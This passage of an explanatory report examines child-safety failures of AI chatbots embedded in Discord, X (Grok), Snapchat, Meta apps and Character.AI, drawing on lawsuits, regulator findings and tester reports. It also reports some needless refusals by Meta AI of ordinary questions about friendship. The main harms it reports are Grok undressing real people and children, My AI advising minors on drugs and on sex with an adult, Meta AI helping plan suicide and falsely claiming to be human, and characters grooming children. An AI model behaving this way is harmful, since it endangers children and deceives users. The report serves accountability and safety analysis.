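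If the complaint reaches the model's maker, the maker can improve the model's refusals or cut off the developer, but it can't delete the picture from Discord. If the bot runs an open model such as Stable Diffusion on the developer's own computer, the maker can't see the request or cut anyone off.

Fewer companies are involved with Midjourney because it both makes the model and runs the bot. It can trace a reported picture back to the prompt and the account. However, when a volunteer moderator deletes a Midjourney picture from a channel, a copy may remain in the company's public gallery.

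### Duties that fall to nobody

These rules leave out some tasks, including passing the complaint on. Discord requires developers to notify it and affected users if someone may have gained unauthorised access to user data. But its Developer Policy doesn't require them to tell Discord or the model's maker when a bot sexualises a child. The developer could send the girl a sympathetic reply, and no one else would learn that the model had produced the picture.

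People who don't use the bot also need looking after. Developers have to give "users of their Application" a way to make reports. If the picture showed a classmate who had never joined Discord, she would not be one of those users. She would have no message to right-click and might not know which server to look for.

Discord's rules for developers and OpenAI's guidance also don't require a moderator to be present while a bot is taking requests. The developer may reasonably assume that moderators look after each server's channels, and the server's owner may reasonably assume that the bot has decent filters, but both may be wrong at the same time.

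Developers may also know less than Discord about users' ages. Discord estimates which users are teenagers and can block them from 18+ commands. But its Developer Policy does not guarantee developers access to that information, and it forbids them to use Discord's data to profile users. This protects privacy, and developers can manage without knowing anyone's age by making the whole bot suitable for a 13-year-old. This arrangement works less well when a user's messages suggest a crisis and the right response depends on whether they are a child.

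Discord alone is responsible for overseeing private contact between members, such as when an adult meets a child in the bot's channel and continues the conversation in direct messages. The moderators can't see those messages, the developer's duties mostly concern the bot, and OpenAI's requirements concern the use of its services. For this reason, some laws place duties on the platform regardless of what its contracts say.

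### What the evidence on contact harm shows

Most of the public evidence comes from governments that are suing Discord. New Jersey sued first, in April 2025, alleging that the company misled parents about Safe Direct Messaging, a feature available from 2017 to 2023. Discord said the feature would automatically scan direct messages for explicit media and delete it. For most of that period the default setting did not scan messages from friends, and the state alleges that Discord knew the scanner missed explicit material even when it was on. Discord said the lawsuit surprised it, given its engagement with the attorney general's office.

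Texas followed with a suit against Discord on 22 May 2026. Cobler (2026) reports that the state cited the case of a 13-year-old girl whose family says someone groomed her on the game platform Roblox and then on Discord before sexually assaulting her in her home. Brazil's government sued on 26 August (Associated Press, *Brazil sues online platform Discord over alleged failures in children protection*, 2026). By then, Nevada, Indiana and Arkansas had also challenged the company's protection of minors (Menon, *Discord é alvo de ações dos EUA, que cobram proteção de menores*, 2026). Florida sued on 15 October, about three weeks after the global launch of age assurance began (WLRN, *Florida AG Uthmeier files suit against Discord*, 2026).

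Despite the many lawsuits, the New Jersey and Texas rulings have not settled the matter. In the New Jersey case, a federal court ruled in April 2026 only that the dispute belonged in state court, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Texas court issued an emergency order on the day the state sued, after hearing from one side (The National Law Review's *Texas AG Secures Temporary Restraining Order Against Discord* (2026)), but had lifted it by 5 June (Bloomberg Law's *Restraining Order Against Discord in Safety Case Lifted for Now* (2026)).

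In July the two sides agreed on a temporary injunction that gave Discord 90 days to introduce in Texas the age checks and default settings it already used in the UK. State AG Report's *AG Paxton Secures Court Order on Discord Child Protection Measures* lists the main terms, which included sending strangers' messages to a request inbox and closing adult spaces to anyone whose age Discord had not checked. The order did not decide whether Discord had broken the law, and Discord admitted nothing.

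Some of the claims are better supported than others. Discord's guide confirms that anyone in a shared server could message a teenager by default. In the Texas hearings, state investigators testified that they had set up an account for a 13-year-old and found many communication features switched on. *Texas Secures Discord Injunction as Child Safety Debate Grows*, an article by Texas Policy Research, a think tank wary of regulating online speech, says Discord disputed that stricter settings were always safer but did not necessarily dispute that its settings differed between countries.

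New Jersey also points to criminal convictions of adults who used Discord to contact children, often while posing as children themselves. These cases show that the harm happens but not how often, because they include only offenders who were caught.

Discord's transparency figures have the opposite weakness. They count many actions but give little detail about each one. Protect Young Eyes' *Discord*, a guide for parents, reports that in the last three months of 2022 Discord disabled 37,102 accounts and removed 17,426 servers for child safety violations. Discord also reported 11,589 accounts to NCMEC, but made only 69 additional reports of serious grooming or endangerment.

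Grooming is harder for software to detect than a known abuse image because it often looks like an ordinary conversation until someone reports it, so the figures don't show that it was rare. They are also four years old and predate the current defaults. Any rise or fall since then could reflect a change in the amount of abuse or in how hard Discord looked for it.

No study isolates people who joined a server to use an AI tool. The lawsuits are about Discord as a whole, and the examples tend to involve games. A teenager who joins an image-bot server, makes six pictures and leaves may receive fewer approaches from strangers than one who spends every evening in a gaming server's voice chat, though a teenager who stays to share pictures and ask for advice may receive just as many. The evidence shows that strangers can reach children through shared servers, and they can do the same on image-bot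 servers, but it doesn't show how often that happens there.

### Do communities make children safer?

Discord's defenders reasonably reply that a community can also protect people. If a 14-year-old asks for pictures of herself looking thinner and thinner, no one notices in a private chat, but in a busy channel an older member may ask whether she's all right, or tell her not to post the name of her school.

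Pamela Wisniewski, Discord's expert witness in Texas, made a version of this argument. She testified that strict defaults could obstruct useful contact, such as peer mentorship and private reports to moderators. She also warned that teenagers might respond to heavy restrictions by opening other accounts, hiding their location or moving to services with fewer rules.

People watching a channel can catch things that a filter misses, but not everything, as Wang and colleagues found on the Stable Diffusion server. They also can't see direct messages, so an older member who would step in if a man made a creepy remark in the channel won't know if the man sends one privately.

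The people in a community may be in trouble themselves. Protect Young Eyes quotes an app-store review by a parent whose son had come across many messages on Discord from people seeking help or talking about suicide and cutting. The parent couldn't tell how old any of them were. One review is weak evidence, but the son would not have seen these messages in a private chatbot. A suicidal 15-year-old might find a friend on such a server, or several suicidal peers and no adult who knows what to do.

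The argument about mentorship is also weaker against Discord's current settings than it would be against a ban. Teenagers can still join servers, talk in the channels and message people they already know. A mentor's first private message still reaches them, though it takes longer. Discord has extended these protections worldwide, though under legal pressure, so it would struggle to argue that they make communities unworkable.

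Wisniewski's warning about evasion is harder to answer, because a teenager who moves to a less careful service may lose both the protections and the helpful strangers. But users can get most of the help they need with an image bot in the open channel, such as advice on which words to type or why the hands look wrong. The 2025 guide for parents describes a setting that turns off direct messages from other server members, and a teenager who used it could still get that help in the channel.

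## When a chatbot's output is posted straight to a social network: Grok on X

A complaint about a bot's picture ought to be simpler to handle on X (formerly Twitter) than on Discord, where it may have to pass between four parties. Elon Musk owns both X and xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, and Grok answers users publicly from its own X account. Musk's companies therefore controlled the model, the bot and the network at the end of 2025, when large numbers of users began telling Grok to undress the people in other users' photographs.

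### How the trend began

Grok has been part of X since December 2024. A user who mentions @grok in a reply gets an answer in the same thread, and most people use it to look things up, check facts or argue. By the summer of 2025, some users had discovered that Grok would also sexualise photographs of real people, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers Grok's app and website as well as its X account.

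The Independent reports that on 29 December X gave users a feature for altering real photos, and within days the practice was a worldwide trend. People replied to photos others had posted and told Grok how to change them, and the edited versions appeared underneath. Masnick and Bode describe in *Grok stories* how Musk joined in by having Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini, then calling the result "perfect". The joke was only at his own expense, but it drew more attention to the edits Grok would make to a photo of anyone.

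The people depicted included children and at least one senior politician. Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, said in a video on X that Grok had undressed her against her will, according to DW's *Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?* (2026). Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

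Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal material would "suffer consequences". Police have arrested several people for using Grok to produce sexual abuse images of children, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC. By July 2026, xAI was suing one of its users over such images and facing lawsuits from other people.

### Six links from a photograph to an audience

Before Grok, someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a real person had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). On X, a single public reply replaced all four steps.

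That reply set off up to six things, and a private chatbot running the same model would do none of them by itself.

| Link | Grok on X | A private chatbot with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's photographs | Already on the page where the user types | The user has to find one and upload it |
| The request | Visible to anyone reading the thread | Visible only to the user and the company |
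| Publication | Grok's answer is a public post | The user has to save the picture and share it |
| Notification | X normally alerts people to replies to their posts | The depicted person may never find out |
| Recommendation | X can show the post to people who follow neither party | None, unless someone posts the picture elsewhere |
| Imitation | Onlookers see what worked and can repeat it | Users have to swap advice somewhere else |

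Uploading a photo to a private chatbot takes only a few seconds, but the user has to decide to do it. On X, the opportunity came up whenever a woman posted a picture of herself, and The Guardian reports that users made their requests to Grok directly under these pictures.

Publication makes a bigger difference. A fake nude made in a private chat is still a violation, and the person who made it may well send it to others, but some of these pictures are never shared. On X, anyone who made one through the Grok account also published it, under a photograph where the depicted person's friends and colleagues might see it.

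If a woman posted the original photo herself, X would probably notify her of the edited version. She could then report it, but the notification also lets a stranger use Grok to humiliate her directly. If someone else posted the photo, X may not notify her. Reporting the image may not have helped much. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which, over three weeks, X removed none of the images that researchers reported as non-consensual nudity, but promptly removed images they reported for copyright infringement.

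There is less evidence about how X's recommendation algorithms spread Grok's posts. Common Sense Media warns that they can carry the posts to enormous audiences, which is plausible, but it doesn't report how often this happened. Fontana and colleagues did not measure how widely the images spread after Grok posted them.

There is better evidence that users imitate each other. The Guardian reported that a PhD student at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts addressed to Grok. Nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors, and users coached each other on what to ask for.

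Imitation doesn't explain all of the abuse. Fontana and colleagues later identified 839 users who had obtained such images. Of these, 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases, and just nine of them accounted for a fifth. People that determined would probably have found a private tool. The other 669 users appeared in the sample only once and are more likely to have acted because the tool was in front of them and others were already using it.

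### Counting the images

In the best-known estimate, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, calculated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH examined a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 9 January, then scaled up the results to the 4.6 million Grok made in that time. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

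With a random sample that large, the 95% margin of error on the 65% figure is about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images in 3 million. The estimate of 23,000 images for children is much less precise because it is based on only about 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

Those ranges don't account for mistakes in judging the pictures. If the analysis wrongly classed one in 500 of the sexualised adults as a child, about a quarter of the 101 would be errors. It could also have missed teenagers who look older than they are.

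Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. CCDH's total of 3 million would therefore include pictures that people requested of themselves. It would also count ten pictures of the same woman as ten images, so it is not the number of victims.

The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million, or 41% of Grok's image posts, but it counted only sexualised images of women. CCDH's figure for women was just under 2 million, so most of the gap between the two headline estimates comes from CCDH also counting images of other people.

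A third count, in Bouchaud's report *Grok Unleashed* for the non-profit AI Forensics, covers 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January, a period that began before the editing feature arrived. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people presented as women. Someone who looked 18 or younger appeared in 2% of the images. That is about four times CCDH's share for children, but it includes people who looked 18 and isn't limited to sexualised images.

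### What X changed, and what outsiders found afterwards

X's first change, on 9 January, was to limit image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature and probably made those who did easier to trace. But subscribers could still ask for the same pictures, and Common Sense Media accused xAI of making money from the abuse instead of stopping it.

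On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothes. Ofcom called this "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. The next day, Common Sense Media's testers found it still "relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes out of Grok, even with a free account. Free accounts were supposed to have lost the feature on X six days earlier, so either the paywall didn't block every request or the testers used another route, such as the app.

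The new measures also did nothing about pictures that Grok had already posted. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still up in mid-January.

Fontana and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of what happened next. X had refused their request for data, so they used ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies from 19 February to 27 March. They collected about 2 million conversations, including 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that they could still retrieve. An AI model picked out 2,643 likely cases of abuse, and one of the researchers reviewed them all alone to limit how many people had to look at disturbing pictures.

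The reviewer confirmed 1,526 cases, or 3.05% of the conversations with images, in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok made it. In 57 of these cases, the user claimed to be the person in the photo. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

The true share could be higher. The images in another 1,436 conversations were no longer available, perhaps because the user or X had deleted them. If all of them had been abusive, the share would be just under 6%.

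About 81% of the people targeted presented as women, and most conversations targeted one person. The study classed 23% of the targets as private individuals, but this figure is very rough because the AI model used to classify people's public roles was right only 52% of the time.

The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so they do not show how much X's restrictions reduced the abuse. CCDH counted all sexualised images, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only those that followed an explicit request to sexualise a real person. They have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the abuse became less common. The Trinity College sample is somewhat more comparable, since it also counted non-consensual requests, but it was small and may not have been representative. It seems likely that the abuse fell a lot, but nobody outside the companies can say by how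 much.

The restrictions did not end the abuse. Cases appeared throughout the study period, and on several days they made up more than 4% of the conversations with images. Many requests were for gradual changes to a person's clothing or pose, which may look harmless to a filter that checks only the text. To catch them, the filter must also check the original photograph and the finished picture.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated material still on xAI's Grok platform.

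In October Ofcom reported in its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults could sometimes open pornography that X had put behind an age gate. Ofcom said this happened only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom narrowed its investigation to focus on illegal content.

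The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) adds that Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok. It also attributes to Reuters a finding that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said outright that the people in them had not consented. This would be a glaring failure, but the article does not date the test, so the finding may describe Grok as it was months earlier.

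Ofcom may have better evidence of its own. It announced that it would use test accounts to audit X and Grok in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). Ofcom's October update on the case gives no results from that audit.

### Grok beyond the deepfakes

Common Sense Media's assessment found many problems with Grok besides the fake images. Between November 2025 and 22 January 2026, its testers used Grok on the app, the website and X through accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds. They rated its overall risk "Unacceptable", as they had Sora's. They also rated the risk "Unacceptable" on seven of their eight principles and "High" on the eighth, the use of data.

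A teenager using Grok alone, without interacting with other users, could have run into many of the failures. The website never asked for a user's age, and the app accepted whatever date of birth people typed. Kids Mode, a setting for younger users, still allowed sexualised images. An animated red panda, the only companion character meant for teenagers, began replying in the adult characters' voices and with sexual content if the conversation went on long enough. When a tester described hearing voices, Grok responded with a theory about government surveillance through "smart drywall".

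The testers also found that @grok on X had looser guardrails than the app. It was more tolerant of stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories, and its replies were shorter and less empathetic. An evaluator who tested only the app would therefore have overestimated the safety of @grok, which posted its answers publicly.

When Common Sense Media (2026) released the assessment, Robbie Torney, who leads its AI assessments, said Grok stood out for "how the failures intersect". Weak age checks are worse in a product that makes sexual images, and both problems are worse if a 14-year-old can publish those images to a whole school.

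The assessment gives examples of failures without the number of prompts tried, so it can't show how often a typical teenager would encounter one. It relies on press reports for the scale of the deepfake problem. It also can't explain why the account on X behaved worse than the app, which might have been due to different instructions, filters or model versions.

### Two readings, and what each predicts for the standalone app

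One explanation is that the model failed. Grok should have refused to undress a real person, and if it had, X would have had nothing to publish or recommend and onlookers would have had nothing to copy. If so, the standalone Grok app should produce the same images when users ask for them. Restricting only the account on X would leave the app as dangerous as before, while a model that reliably refused would solve the problem in both places.

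The other reading is that the social network mattered more than the model. Tools for making fake nudes existed long before December 2025, but Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, told The New York Times that none had been as easy to use, as widely available or as closely tied to a major social network. The newspaper found that Grok's output in those few days exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. If so, the Grok app would also make the images, but fewer people would ask for them and fewer of them would reach the person depicted or anyone who knows her. Taking Grok out of public replies would then prevent a lot of harm even if the model stayed the same.

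The app would comply under either reading, so showing that it does comply is not enough to determine which is right. The readings differ on how many people would use the app this way and how far the pictures would spread.

There is good evidence that the app complied. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material online, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Engadget wrote that the app was reportedly still making undressed images of real people after X restricted the feature on 14 January. These reports and the failures in Kids Mode show that the risk came from Grok itself as well as from its deployment on X.

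There are no comparable figures for how often it happened in the app. Outsiders could count the images on X because Grok posted them publicly, but a picture made in the app leaves no public trace unless someone shares it. The Internet Watch Foundation's finding shows that the abuse occurred there, but not whether it involved dozens of users or hundreds of thousands.

The timing of the trend does not show whether the craze grew because Grok was on a social network or because photo editing became easier. Grok had complied with requests to sexualise photos on X since the summer, but the practice became a craze only after the editing feature arrived in late December. That feature made editing easier and also put the option in front of X's users. Comparing X in summer with X in winter also provides little evidence about the app, because both cases took place on the network.

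X also has a problem with sexual images made with AI tools other than Grok. In *Sexualized images on X*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says the problem extends far beyond Grok and quotes a post inviting people to see a neighbour without clothes. Making Grok safer would not stop people from creating such images with other tools, but faster removal and better handling of complaints would help the people pictured, whichever tool was used.

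A refusal by the model is still the best protection for someone whose photo is already online, because it doesn't depend on her noticing the misuse. But Grok's refusals were unreliable even after X had announced a fix. When one failed on X, the picture was posted straight to an audience, whereas in the Grok app the user still had to choose to share it. The unreliable refusals and the automatic posting therefore both contributed to the harm, and together they were worse than either would have been alone.

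xAI could test the remaining disagreement with its own records. It would need to compare the app with the account on X and work out how many image users in each had asked for sexualised pictures of real people, and how many they had obtained. It could then check how many of the app's pictures later turned up in public posts on X. Researchers can't do this from outside. AlgorithmWatch says that X blocked its research too, and Ofcom said in February that it was unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

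## Chatbots and user-made characters inside social apps

A teenager's conversation with a chatbot inside Snapchat or Instagram is usually private, unlike Grok's replies on X, but the app still affects the risks. It can put an assistant in front of children who weren't looking for one, and give that assistant correct or incorrect information about them. It can also let users write characters for others to talk to, so that a stranger's instructions shape what the model tells a child.

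### My AI's place among a teenager's friends

Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, began considering an AI feature in January 2023. It launched My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's models, for paying subscribers on 27 February and gave it to all British users on 19 April. The dates come from the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), the UK privacy regulator's account of its investigation into My AI.

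Internet Matters' *Snapchat privacy settings guide* explains that Snap automatically adds its chatbot, My AI, to everyone's contact list, and that only Snapchat+ subscribers can unpin or remove it. A 13-year-old who had never thought of downloading a chatbot would therefore find one at the top of their chats and have to pay to remove it.

In March 2023, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 25.5% of Snapchat+'s daily users in the UK and about 35.5% of My AI's daily users before its general release, when only subscribers had it. After My AI opened to everyone, they made up about 13% of its monthly users in April, close to their share of Snapchat as a whole. Snap had therefore tried out a new and unpredictable product on a group with an unusually large share of teenagers.

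Testers soon got alarming answers from My AI. In March 2023 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, told it that he was 15 and planning a birthday party, and it gave him advice on masking the smell of alcohol and cannabis. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises social media, posed as a 13-year-old girl going away with a 31-year-old man, and My AI suggested ways to make her first sexual experience special. Both testers had made the age clear in the conversation, so missing age data can't explain those replies.

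In its lawsuit against Snap, the state of Utah claims that senior engineering managers at the company called the rollout of My AI "reckless" because of insufficient testing, and that employees warned the chatbot "can be tricked into saying just about anything" (Utah Policy, *Majority of Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit unredacted, exposing “reckless” AI rollout*). Utah, as the plaintiff, selected these remarks from Snap's internal records, but they are consistent with what the testers found.

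### What Snap sends with each message

The ICO decision describes what happens when a user writes to My AI:

1. Snap sends OpenAI the message with some of the user's earlier ones, an indication of whether the user is under 18, their city or region if they have allowed access to their location, and Snap's own instructions for the chatbot.
2. OpenAI's model writes a reply.
3. Snap checks the reply against a list of terms and shows an error message if it finds one. Some sensitive questions instead bring up vetted information and self-help resources.
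4. If the message suggests that the user wants to buy something, Snap also sends it to Microsoft, along with the user's age group and an identifier. Microsoft generates an advertisement, which appears inside My AI's reply.

A 14-year-old who asks a chatbot what to wear to a party may get a paid suggestion, which could confuse them because the chatbot appears alongside their friends in the app.

Snap told the regulator that My AI does not collect data about what people do elsewhere in Snapchat. It does keep a summary of earlier conversations, which lets it "remember" facts about the user. Utah alleges that My AI also collects location data when a user has switched on Ghost Mode, which hides their location from friends, and that Snap didn't disclose this. A teenager could easily assume that Ghost Mode hides their location from My AI too.

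My AI's protections for teenagers rely on Snapchat's age data. Snap acknowledges in its *2025 Annual Report* that users' self-reported dates of birth may be wrong. To compensate, it also infers each user's age and gives My AI the lower of the two ages. If a 13-year-old signs up as a 20-year-old but Snap infers that they are 15, My AI should treat them as a minor. If Snap also infers an adult age, My AI is told as fact that the user is an adult. That could be worse than receiving no age at all, since a cautious model might otherwise have taken a mention of homework as a sign that the user was a minor.

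### The official cases against Snap

The ICO opened its investigation in June 2023. That October it provisionally found that Snap had launched My AI without properly assessing the risks to users' data, and it threatened to make Snap stop processing British users' data for the chatbot until Snap completed a proper assessment. Snap's first two assessments described the risks as "compounded" for 13- to 17-year-olds but listed no extra measures to protect them. Snap had also changed the notice shown to new users, removing advice against sharing sensitive information despite evidence that people were sharing such information.

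Snap's fifth assessment, submitted in November 2023, was much more thorough and identified seven risks. One was that teenagers might confide too much in My AI and depend on it for emotional support, which could leave them isolated or lonely. Snap also considered it "probable" that teenagers would see unsuitable content if it took no precautions. It rated that risk as high without its protections and medium with them.

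The regulator accepted this assessment and closed the case in May 2024 without an enforcement notice. In the earlier versions, Snap had recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers, which would have obliged it to consult the regulator before launch. Snap said in a signed witness statement that it had recorded this by mistake, and the regulator accepted the explanation.

The outcome is weak evidence about whether My AI was safe. The regulator decided that Snap had now assessed the risks, but it expressly didn't endorse Snap's conclusions. One conclusion was that people would "if anything" be more tentative with My AI than with a search engine. This is hard to reconcile with an internal document from April 2023 that described the product as an "AI best friend". In its closing statement, the ICO (2024) warned companies to deal with such risks before bringing generative AI products to market.

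The American case has produced even less public evidence. On 16 January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, said it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department. Its investigation had "uncovered reason to believe Snap is violating or is about to violate the law", according to EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025). The complaint was not public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025). Two commissioners issued statements opposing the referral, but the FTC recorded them as absent from the vote, which was three to none.

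Snap replied that My AI had "rigorous safety and privacy processes" and that the FTC lacked concrete evidence (Reuters, *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot*, 2025). It also raised free-speech concerns and objected to the timing, days before a change of president (GZERO Media, *The FTC's concern about Snapchat's My AI chatbot*). In August 2025 Snap told investors that My AI was still under scrutiny (Swift, *Snap warns of continued regulatory risk from US 'My AI' chatbot probe*, 2025). It remains unclear whether the Justice Department will ever bring a case.

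Utah's lawsuit is more likely to test the evidence. The Utah Department of Commerce (2025) announced it in June 2025, and the claims about My AI are part of a wider case about addictive design, drug sales and sexual extortion. Snap asked a federal court to intervene, but in March 2026 the judge declined because doing so might interfere with the state's case (Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026)). The My AI claims therefore remain with the state court.

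Since 2023, Snapchat's Family Centre has begun letting parents see whether their teenager talks to My AI and switch the chatbot off. But My AI was still in teenagers' chat feeds in October 2026, according to *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend*, an article by SOMI, a Dutch group that is challenging Snap. Snap warns that My AI's answers may be incorrect, harmful or misleading and advises users not to share sensitive information. SOMI doubts that this gets through to a 13-year-old who has just fallen out with a friend. It cites a Dutch survey in which 51% of AI users aged 16 to 34 sometimes told chatbots personal information. The respondents were mostly adults and used all kinds of chatbots, but 13-year-olds are probably no more guarded.

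### Meta AI in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger

Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, into apps that teenagers already used to message their friends. It also offers the assistant as a separate app, whose public feed caused problems in 2025. On Instagram, teenagers could talk to the general assistant or to AI characters with names and personalities.

In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) advised that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI in any of these forms. Its adult testers, who worked with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab and used accounts registered to teenagers, found that Meta AI missed clear signs of self-harm and suicide risk. It would help plan a joint suicide, drug use or a bullying campaign against other pupils, but it refused to answer reasonable questions about friendship and growing up, with replies such as "Sorry, I can't help".

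A standard refusal test would probably miss two of the findings. The companions claimed to be real people with families and said they had seen the teenager "in the hallway". Meta AI also brought up worrying details from earlier chats, such as extreme weight-loss goals. A teenager trying to stop thinking about her weight could ask about homework and get a reply about her diet.

The announcement uses words such as "regularly" and "readily" but doesn't give a failure rate, and the testers were looking for failures. An ordinary teenager might use Meta AI for months without seeing a failure, but even a fairly rare one could be catastrophic for a teenager who is planning suicide.

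Meta's policies were part of the problem. Earlier that month Reuters had published extracts from internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. When a model is tested against a company's written standard, any reply the standard permits will count as a success.

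Meta then changed both the model and the service. At the end of August 2025, it said it was training its AI not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and not to have romantic conversations with them. It also restricted teenagers to characters meant for education and creativity. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. The suspension also covered people who had given an adult date of birth but whom Meta's software judged to be teenagers. Those affected could still use the general assistant.

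In July 2026 Meta began alerting parents if a teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. The alerts went first to parents using Instagram's supervision tools in the US, UK, Australia and Canada (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). Meta said it was erring on the side of caution, so some parents will get a frightening alert about a harmless conversation, such as one about a history essay or a song lyric. In October Meta added supervision to the Meta AI app, which lets parents see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

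That is a reasonable compromise on privacy. A 15-year-old questioning their sexuality may need to ask someone other than a parent, though even a list of topics could reveal more than they want. The bigger limitation is that the alerts and topic lists help only families who have set up supervision.

### How a stranger's character reaches a child

Character.AI became the best-known service for user-made characters. A user creates one by giving it a name, a picture, a short description and a greeting, which is the first message other people will see. The user can also write a longer "definition" that describes the character's personality and includes sample dialogue. The user chooses whether to keep the character private, share it by link or make it public.

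When another user starts a chat, the service gives its model the creator's text and the conversation so far. The model writes each reply, so the creator doesn't need to be online and never sees the chat. Meta's AI Studio, which opened to Americans in July 2024, works similarly. Users choose a character's name, personality, tone and picture, and can offer it to other people on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp.

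Suppose a 19-year-old writes a boyfriend character who is "protective" and gets jealous when the user mentions friends. He may have meant it as a joke or as fiction for adults. A lonely 14-year-old sees a handsome face and the greeting "Where have you been? I was worried." She may not be able to see the instructions that define the character, because creators can hide them. When the character sulks about her going to a sleepover, she has no way to know that a stranger wrote it to act jealous.

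Users are most likely to find the characters that other people already use. Character.AI recommends characters and displays how many interactions each has had. This count favours characters that keep people talking, which they can do by telling good stories or by making users feel guilty about leaving.

Moderators have to review both the character and its conversations. A filter can reject a character definition that explicitly describes sex with a child, but "a kind teacher who has a secret" could lead to a detective story or to grooming. The conversations are private, so nobody else can object, as other members might if a bot said the same thing on a Discord server. The company has to rely on automated filters and user reports, and a 14-year-old who thinks she is in love with a character is unlikely to report it.

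User-made characters can also hurt people who have never used the service. In 2024 journalists found Character.AI chatbots that imitated Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who had died by suicide, and Brianna Ghey, a murdered 16-year-old. Character.AI deleted the chatbots. Testing the model would not have protected the families, because the harm came from someone's decision to make and publish the characters.

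### What tests with children's accounts found

In September 2025, two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published a test of Character.AI. Adults using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters and logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation. The groups chose which characters to talk to and counted a wide range of behaviour as harmful, so the figure does not estimate what a typical child would see. However, bad luck or a few trick questions could not account for a figure this high.

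The test also can't show how much the characters' creators contributed, because the groups did not run the same conversations on the model without the character definitions. A Wall Street Journal investigation of Meta's chatbots, published in April 2025, comes closer to showing this. The newspaper found that both user-made characters and Meta AI, the company's own assistant, would engage in sexual role play with users who said they were minors.

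Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses its chatbots gave to under-18s in a 30-day period, but it still tightened the restrictions for minors. If Meta's figure and the newspaper's findings are both right, sexual content was rare in ordinary use but easy for a child to get by asking. Banning user-made characters would have removed some of the invitations to sexual chat, but the official assistant would have produced it just as readily.

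### Lawsuits over users' deaths and the ban on under-18s

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) describes him as having been in a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families later sued it too.

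Character.AI said it took safety seriously and pointed to notices reminding users that characters are not real. In December 2024 it introduced a separate, more conservative model for under-18s and gave them a narrower choice of characters. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

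In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused a death or which part of the product was at fault.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a daily time limit in the meantime, and would introduce age assurance to enforce the rule. Teenagers could still use the app for things like making stories and videos. The ban was much stronger than another filter because it did not depend on every character and reply being acceptable, but the company had to identify which users were teenagers. Some of them would also abruptly lose a character they had confided in for months, which is presumably why the company phased the ban in.

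### Children's chats in a bankruptcy sale

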